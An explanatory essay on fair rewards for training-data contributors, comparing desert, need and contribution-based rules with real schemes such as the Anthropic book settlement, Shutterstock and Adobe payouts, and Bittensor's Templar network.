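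Utilitarianism treats a correct diagnosis as equally valuable wherever it happens, which is attractive in a public health system. Rawls objected that it ignores the separateness of persons. A patient may accept a painful operation for the sake of a longer life, but two extra correct diagnoses at hospital B do not compensate a patient whose tumour was missed at hospital A. Maximising total benefit can also conflict with rewarding desert when deciding how much data to collect, as Alkarmi and colleagues found for Shapley payments.

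The best argument for desert is that it treats hospitals as responsible for what they do. If two hospitals have equally poor images, equality, need and total benefit do not by themselves distinguish the one that could not afford a better scanner from the one that had a better scanner but did not bother to use it properly. Many people would think the second has a weaker claim to benefit from the other hospitals' work. But this argument supports desert only where hospitals had a real choice.

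### Mixed rules

Desert can be combined with other principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern desert principles usually cover only distribution among working adults and leave basic needs to other principles. A pool could guarantee every hospital a model that is good enough for safe use and reward contribution above that level. Suppose the full model is 92% accurate, the guaranteed minimum is 88%, and three hospitals' contributions are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. If the largest contributor gets the full model and the 4 points above the minimum are awarded in proportion to contribution, the hospitals get models with accuracies of 92%, 90% and about 88.7%. With no minimum and accuracy strictly proportional to contribution, the figures would be 92%, 46% and about 15%.

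A guaranteed minimum can weaken the incentive to contribute. In the earlier example of ten identical hospitals, each nets 0.811 under accuracy shaping after the cost of its data. If a model with an accuracy of 0.82 were free, every hospital would want to stop contributing, and there would be no data to train the free model. The minimum is easier to sustain if contributors keep more of the gain. If a hospital that supplies 215 data points gets the full model, and one that supplies fewer gets only the minimum, a hospital nets 0.885 by contributing when the other nine do, which is more than the 0.82 it would get for free.

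Another option is to vary how soon contributors get improvements. In Lin and colleagues' method, contributors that add more are more likely to receive the latest model in each round, but all of them eventually reach equally good models. A single number controls how strongly contribution affects the chance of being picked. A contributor with a measured contribution of 0.04 is 2.7 times as likely to be picked in each draw as one with 0.03 when this number is 1/100, but only 1.1 times as likely when it is 1/10.

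Lin and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 30 contributors whose data had different amounts of noise. With the setting at 1/100, the correlation between a contributor's noise and its model's average loss during training was 0.71, so contributors with cleaner data tended to do better. The correlation fell to 0.12 at 1/10 and to about zero at 1,000. Even at 1/100, the contributors' accuracies had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. At 1/150, the setting used in the main tests, the worst-performing contributor averaged 60.3% accuracy during training, compared with 27.9% for the worst performer among contributors training alone.

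A delay is easier to defend than a permanently worse model, though patients may still suffer while they wait. Lin and colleagues compare contributors with noisy data to hospitals with smaller equipment budgets, so their rule would also make underfunded hospitals wait longest.

A pool with licence income can use different principles to share the model and the money. City, Valley and Island had $100,000 to divide and had incurred costs of $24,000, $8,000 and $48,000 respectively. The pool could give all three the full model, repay their costs and divide the remaining $20,000 by contribution, in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. City would receive $36,000, Valley $14,000 and Island $50,000. Island would no longer lose money by joining, and City would still keep the largest surplus, $12,000.

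This arrangement would need checks on costs, since a hospital could otherwise inflate its bills, and a minimum contribution from every hospital able to make one. A hospital that then chose to take less care over its images would lose part of its share of the surplus, but its patients would still have the same model as everyone else's.

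## How contributors of training data are paid in practice

Most people now paid for training data are paid under much simpler rules than the Shapley value. A court settlement pays the same amount for every book, and stock-photo companies pay according to the number of images and sales. Some of these rules match an idea of desert, though often not one based on contribution.

### A flat sum for every pirated book

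In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for copying their books without permission. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering 482,460 works (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%.

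The *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025), which the parties filed with the court, divides the money in two steps:

1. Subtract lawyers' fees and other expenses from the fund.
2. Divide the rest equally among the works for which someone has filed a valid claim.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports a calculation that the settlement comes to $3,127.28 per work. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the first instalment is $2,203.56, with payments due to start in late November 2026. A settlement administrator checks who owns each work, but nobody measures how much the work helped a model. If owners had claimed every listed work, each work would have earned about $2,855. Claimants receive the extra $272 because other owners did not file, so they did nothing to deserve it.

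The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) explains that the awards are equal because Anthropic "pirated works alike". This treats the payment as compensation for a wrong. Equal amounts make sense if the wrong was the same each time, but less so if compensation should match each owner's loss. The owners of a $200 medical reference book and a $5 novel receive the same sum, although Anthropic avoided paying much more for the reference book.

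Contribution cannot explain the payments. The judge had ruled that training on the three authors' books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The court found that Anthropic had copied only some of the pirated books for training, and the final order records Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released models had trained on the two pirate datasets. The Associated Press (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train Claude.

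Suppose two books would improve a model equally, and a company downloads one from a pirate library but buys and scans the other. Under a settlement like this one, the pirated book's copyright owners get about $3,100, while the purchased book's copyright owners get only their usual share of the sale.

The conditions for payment also show that it is based on entitlement, a claim under existing rules. A book qualified only if it was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Writer Beware quotes an author who lost the payment for three books because a publisher had not registered them. The publisher Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for such failures, according to the Authors Guild.

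Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports another complaint, from an author who had registered several books together. The settlement counts each registration number as one work, so ten books under one number would earn about $3,100 instead of $31,000. The court overruled the objections about which works counted, noting that owners keep their legal claims over works not on the settlement's list. One class member has appealed, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books.

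### Authors, publishers and lawyers

In the Anthropic copyright settlement, an author and a publisher who both claim a book each get half by default. Co-authors divide their half equally. If a university press and three co-authors share $3,000, the press gets $1,500 and each author gets $500, even if one of them wrote most of the book. Textbooks have no default split, so their owners must work out the shares from their contracts. Authors who own all the rights, including many who self-publish, keep the whole payment. A court-appointed special master settles disputes, and disputed works must wait for a later round of payments, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

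Many authors resent the publishers' half and complain that publishers did not write the books, an objection based on effort or contribution. A publisher could reply that it edited and sold the books and took a financial risk. But the settlement pays publishers because an exclusive licence makes them legal owners of the publication rights, regardless of how much they did for a particular book. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement, which Writer Beware calculates could bring it about $21 million. The even split is meant to reflect common contract terms. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the parties made it an optional default because they could not review every contract.

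Joint ownership also created an opportunity for hold-ups, because one owner who opted out removed the book from the settlement for all its owners and could then have demanded money from the others to bring it back. The court had the official notice prohibit such deals and warn that any demands would be brought to the court's attention. Valid opt-outs covered only 1,802 works, though about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own lawsuits.

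An author who spent ten years on a book gets the same as one who spent a month, but the lawyers' pay did depend on hours of work. They first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, and later for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. The judge thought even the lower figure would be a windfall for the time they had spent. She started from 34,381.6 hours of completed and expected work, worth about $27 million at their usual rates, and awarded 3.75 times that amount.

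### Shares of licensing revenue

Shutterstock, a company that licenses images, videos and music, also sells collections of them for training AI. Under terms it last updated in October 2024, contributors receive an average of 20% of the revenue from these sales. Each person's share depends on how much of their content, including descriptions and keywords, is in the collections sold. Shutterstock keeps the records, and contributors cannot see which of their works went into which sale.

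Suppose a customer pays Shutterstock $1 million for 10 million images. Contributors share $200,000, or two cents an image. Someone with 5,000 similar photographs of tomatoes earns $100, while someone with the only 50 photographs of a rare machine fault earns $1. Volume is a crude measure of contribution, and paying by volume encourages contributors to upload many similar pictures if Shutterstock will accept them. Since June 2023, Shutterstock has accepted some content for AI training that it would reject from its ordinary marketplace.

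Payments per image have been tiny. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) describes a survey by the photographer Robert Kneschke that found a median payment of $0.0069 per image. The highest was $0.0378, or about $56 for a portfolio of 1,480 images. At the median rate, that portfolio would have earned about $10. Payment can also arrive long after a sale. TurboSquid, which Shutterstock owns, tells its 3D artists in *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?* to expect payments every three to six months.

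Adobe pays a yearly bonus to people whose work it considers for training Firefly, its family of image and video generators. The bonus paid in September 2026 depended on the content that Adobe had considered for training over the previous year and the number of licences customers bought for that content in the same period. Adobe (2023) said that the first bonus gave more weight to licences. Adobe has not published the full formula, according to an answer on its community forum in *Adobe firefly bonus programme in 2025* (2025).

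Licence sales measure an image's value to the people who want to use it, which may differ from its value for training a model. A popular photograph of a handshake could sell hundreds of times but barely improve a model trained on thousands of other handshakes. Basing pay on sales also gives contributors a reason to fake them. Adobe warns that it may close the accounts and cancel the bonuses of contributors who inflate their downloads.

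Contributors have no right to Adobe's bonus. Adobe says its existing terms already allow it to train on their work, and that it pays the bonus at its own discretion. Shutterstock lets contributors keep their work out of future training collections, but Adobe currently does not. The bonus is based on what people have already supplied, as a deserved reward would be, but Adobe may also be paying it to keep them uploading.

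### Open networks that pay for improvement

Some networks let anyone with suitable computers join a training run over the internet and earn cryptocurrency. In 2025, a network called Templar trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters this way. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain project that pays people for work on AI. Its payment system, Gauntlet, works roughly as follows:

1. Each participant trains the current model on an assigned portion of text and submits an update.
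2. Other participants, called validators, apply the update to the model and measure how much its error falls.
3. They also check whether the update helps more on the assigned text than on other text, which suggests that the participant did its own work.
4. Participants whose updates score better over many rounds earn more.

Of these schemes, this one comes closest to paying for measured contribution, but it rewards people for computing power, and the people who wrote the training text earn nothing from it. The third step is necessary because the validators test each update separately. Without it, two people who submitted the same update could both get full credit, even though the second copy adds nothing.

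Paying people to measure contributions can create a second free-rider problem. Bittensor also pays the validators who score contributions, and some have copied other validators' scores to avoid doing the tests themselves. The project responded by letting validators keep their scores secret for a time.

### Groups that share the model

In a data-sharing group, the main reward is often the joint model, as with the five drug companies that trained OpenFold3 on their private protein structures. A group that gives every member the same model does not need to measure contributions to decide the rewards. It can limit free-riding by requiring each member to supply a minimum amount of data to join. Equal rewards are easier to defend when members supply similar amounts of data, as the five companies did, though similar amounts do not guarantee equal contributions.

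Researchers continue to propose stricter rules. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Chinese high-speed rail in which train stations and weather stations jointly predict passenger numbers. Participants might send useless or outdated updates and still collect the joint model, so the system makes access depend on each participant's Shapley score. The score reflects how well the participant's data help predict rare events, as well as the data's variety, quality and timeliness. The paper reports that the system still worked when 90% of participants were malicious.

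They reject Shutterstock's rule of paying by number of records because it undervalues rare events. But a quiet station may have few rare events to report, however carefully it keeps its records. If its score is too low, its passengers could miss out on better forecasts.

### Pricing text by training gain

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to price text for language models by how much it improves them. Their formula is:

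price = base price × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The score runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much it matters. It combines a rating of the text's quality with three estimates of the text's effect on a small text classifier. One of these estimates, the training gain, is the source's leave-one-out value.

The tests of the method covered general instructions, mathematics and computer code. The table gives the average rank correlation between each measure and the training gain used as the standard. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings of the sources are identical.

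| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Training gain | 0.986 |
| Combined score | 0.483 |
| Number of rows | 0.203 |
| Number of tokens | −0.007 |
| Shapley value | −0.042 |
| Influence functions | −0.932 |

The first result is weaker than it looks because it compares the classifier's training gain with a standard that comes from the same classifier. It does not show that the method would work for a large language model. The test was also small, with 12 training examples per subject divided among four sources. Xu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call the results preliminary.

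The combined score, which sets the price, did much worse. With its standard weights, it identified neither of the two best sources in any of the three subjects. Even the highest-ranked source in each subject had a negative training gain, of about −0.013, so the classifier did slightly better without it. A rule that paid only for improvement would have paid nothing for any source. The proposed formula still gives every source a positive price, because it rescales the results to a range of 0 to 1 and pays for every token.

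Paying by the token also gives contributors a reason to copy data. In a separate test with duplicated noisy text, the combined score still ranked the original best source first, while simple counting moved the noisy text up. But a source's payment depends on its token count as well as its score. Suppose the base price is $10 per million tokens and β is 1. A source with 100 million tokens earns $1,000 if its score is 0 and $2,000 if its score is 1. The owner of the source that scores 0 can also earn $2,000 by submitting it twice, unless the buyer removes duplicates.

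The proposal includes a record of the training process that would reveal later tampering. A seller could use it to check that nobody had changed the figures, but not that the buyer had calculated them correctly.

### Why simple rules persist

Simple payment rules cost much less to apply than measuring each work's contribution. The US District Court for the Northern District of California put the cost of administering the book settlement at about $15 million, or $34 per claimed work. Estimating Shapley values by adding the works to a model one at a time would require training 440,490 models for a single random order. Even at an hour per model, which is far too little for a large language model, this would take 50 years of computing. Faster methods avoid the retraining, but they need access to the developer's own training run, and their results would still contain measurement error. For stock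 photographs, even a one-cent measurement per image would have cost more than the median payment in Kneschke's survey.

Flat sums are also easier to predict. Authors knew they would get about $3,000 per work when they decided whether to accept the settlement or sue separately. Under a contribution rule, they would have had to decide without knowing how much their books had contributed to a model, or wait for experts to resolve the question. The judge valued the settlement partly because it avoided a long trial and appeals, and a dispute over half a million contribution scores would have undone much of that benefit.

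Contributors' pay depends partly on their bargaining power. US copyright law lets a court award damages for a registered work without proof of what the owner lost, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Across all 482,460 works, that comes to between about $362 million and $72 billion. The owners could therefore threaten Anthropic with an enormous award even if no single book had made much difference to a model. Stock photographers have much less power. They have already agreed to terms that allow training, and a company loses little when one of them leaves. It would lose far more if they all left together, but each photographer negotiates alone.

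Finally, no general legal right entitles people to payment in proportion to how much they improved a model. An author who wanted to be paid that way would need a contract that promised it or a new law that required it. The book settlement does not prevent such a contract or law in the future. It ends owners' claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, but not claims about what its models produce or about anything the company does on or after August 25, 2025.
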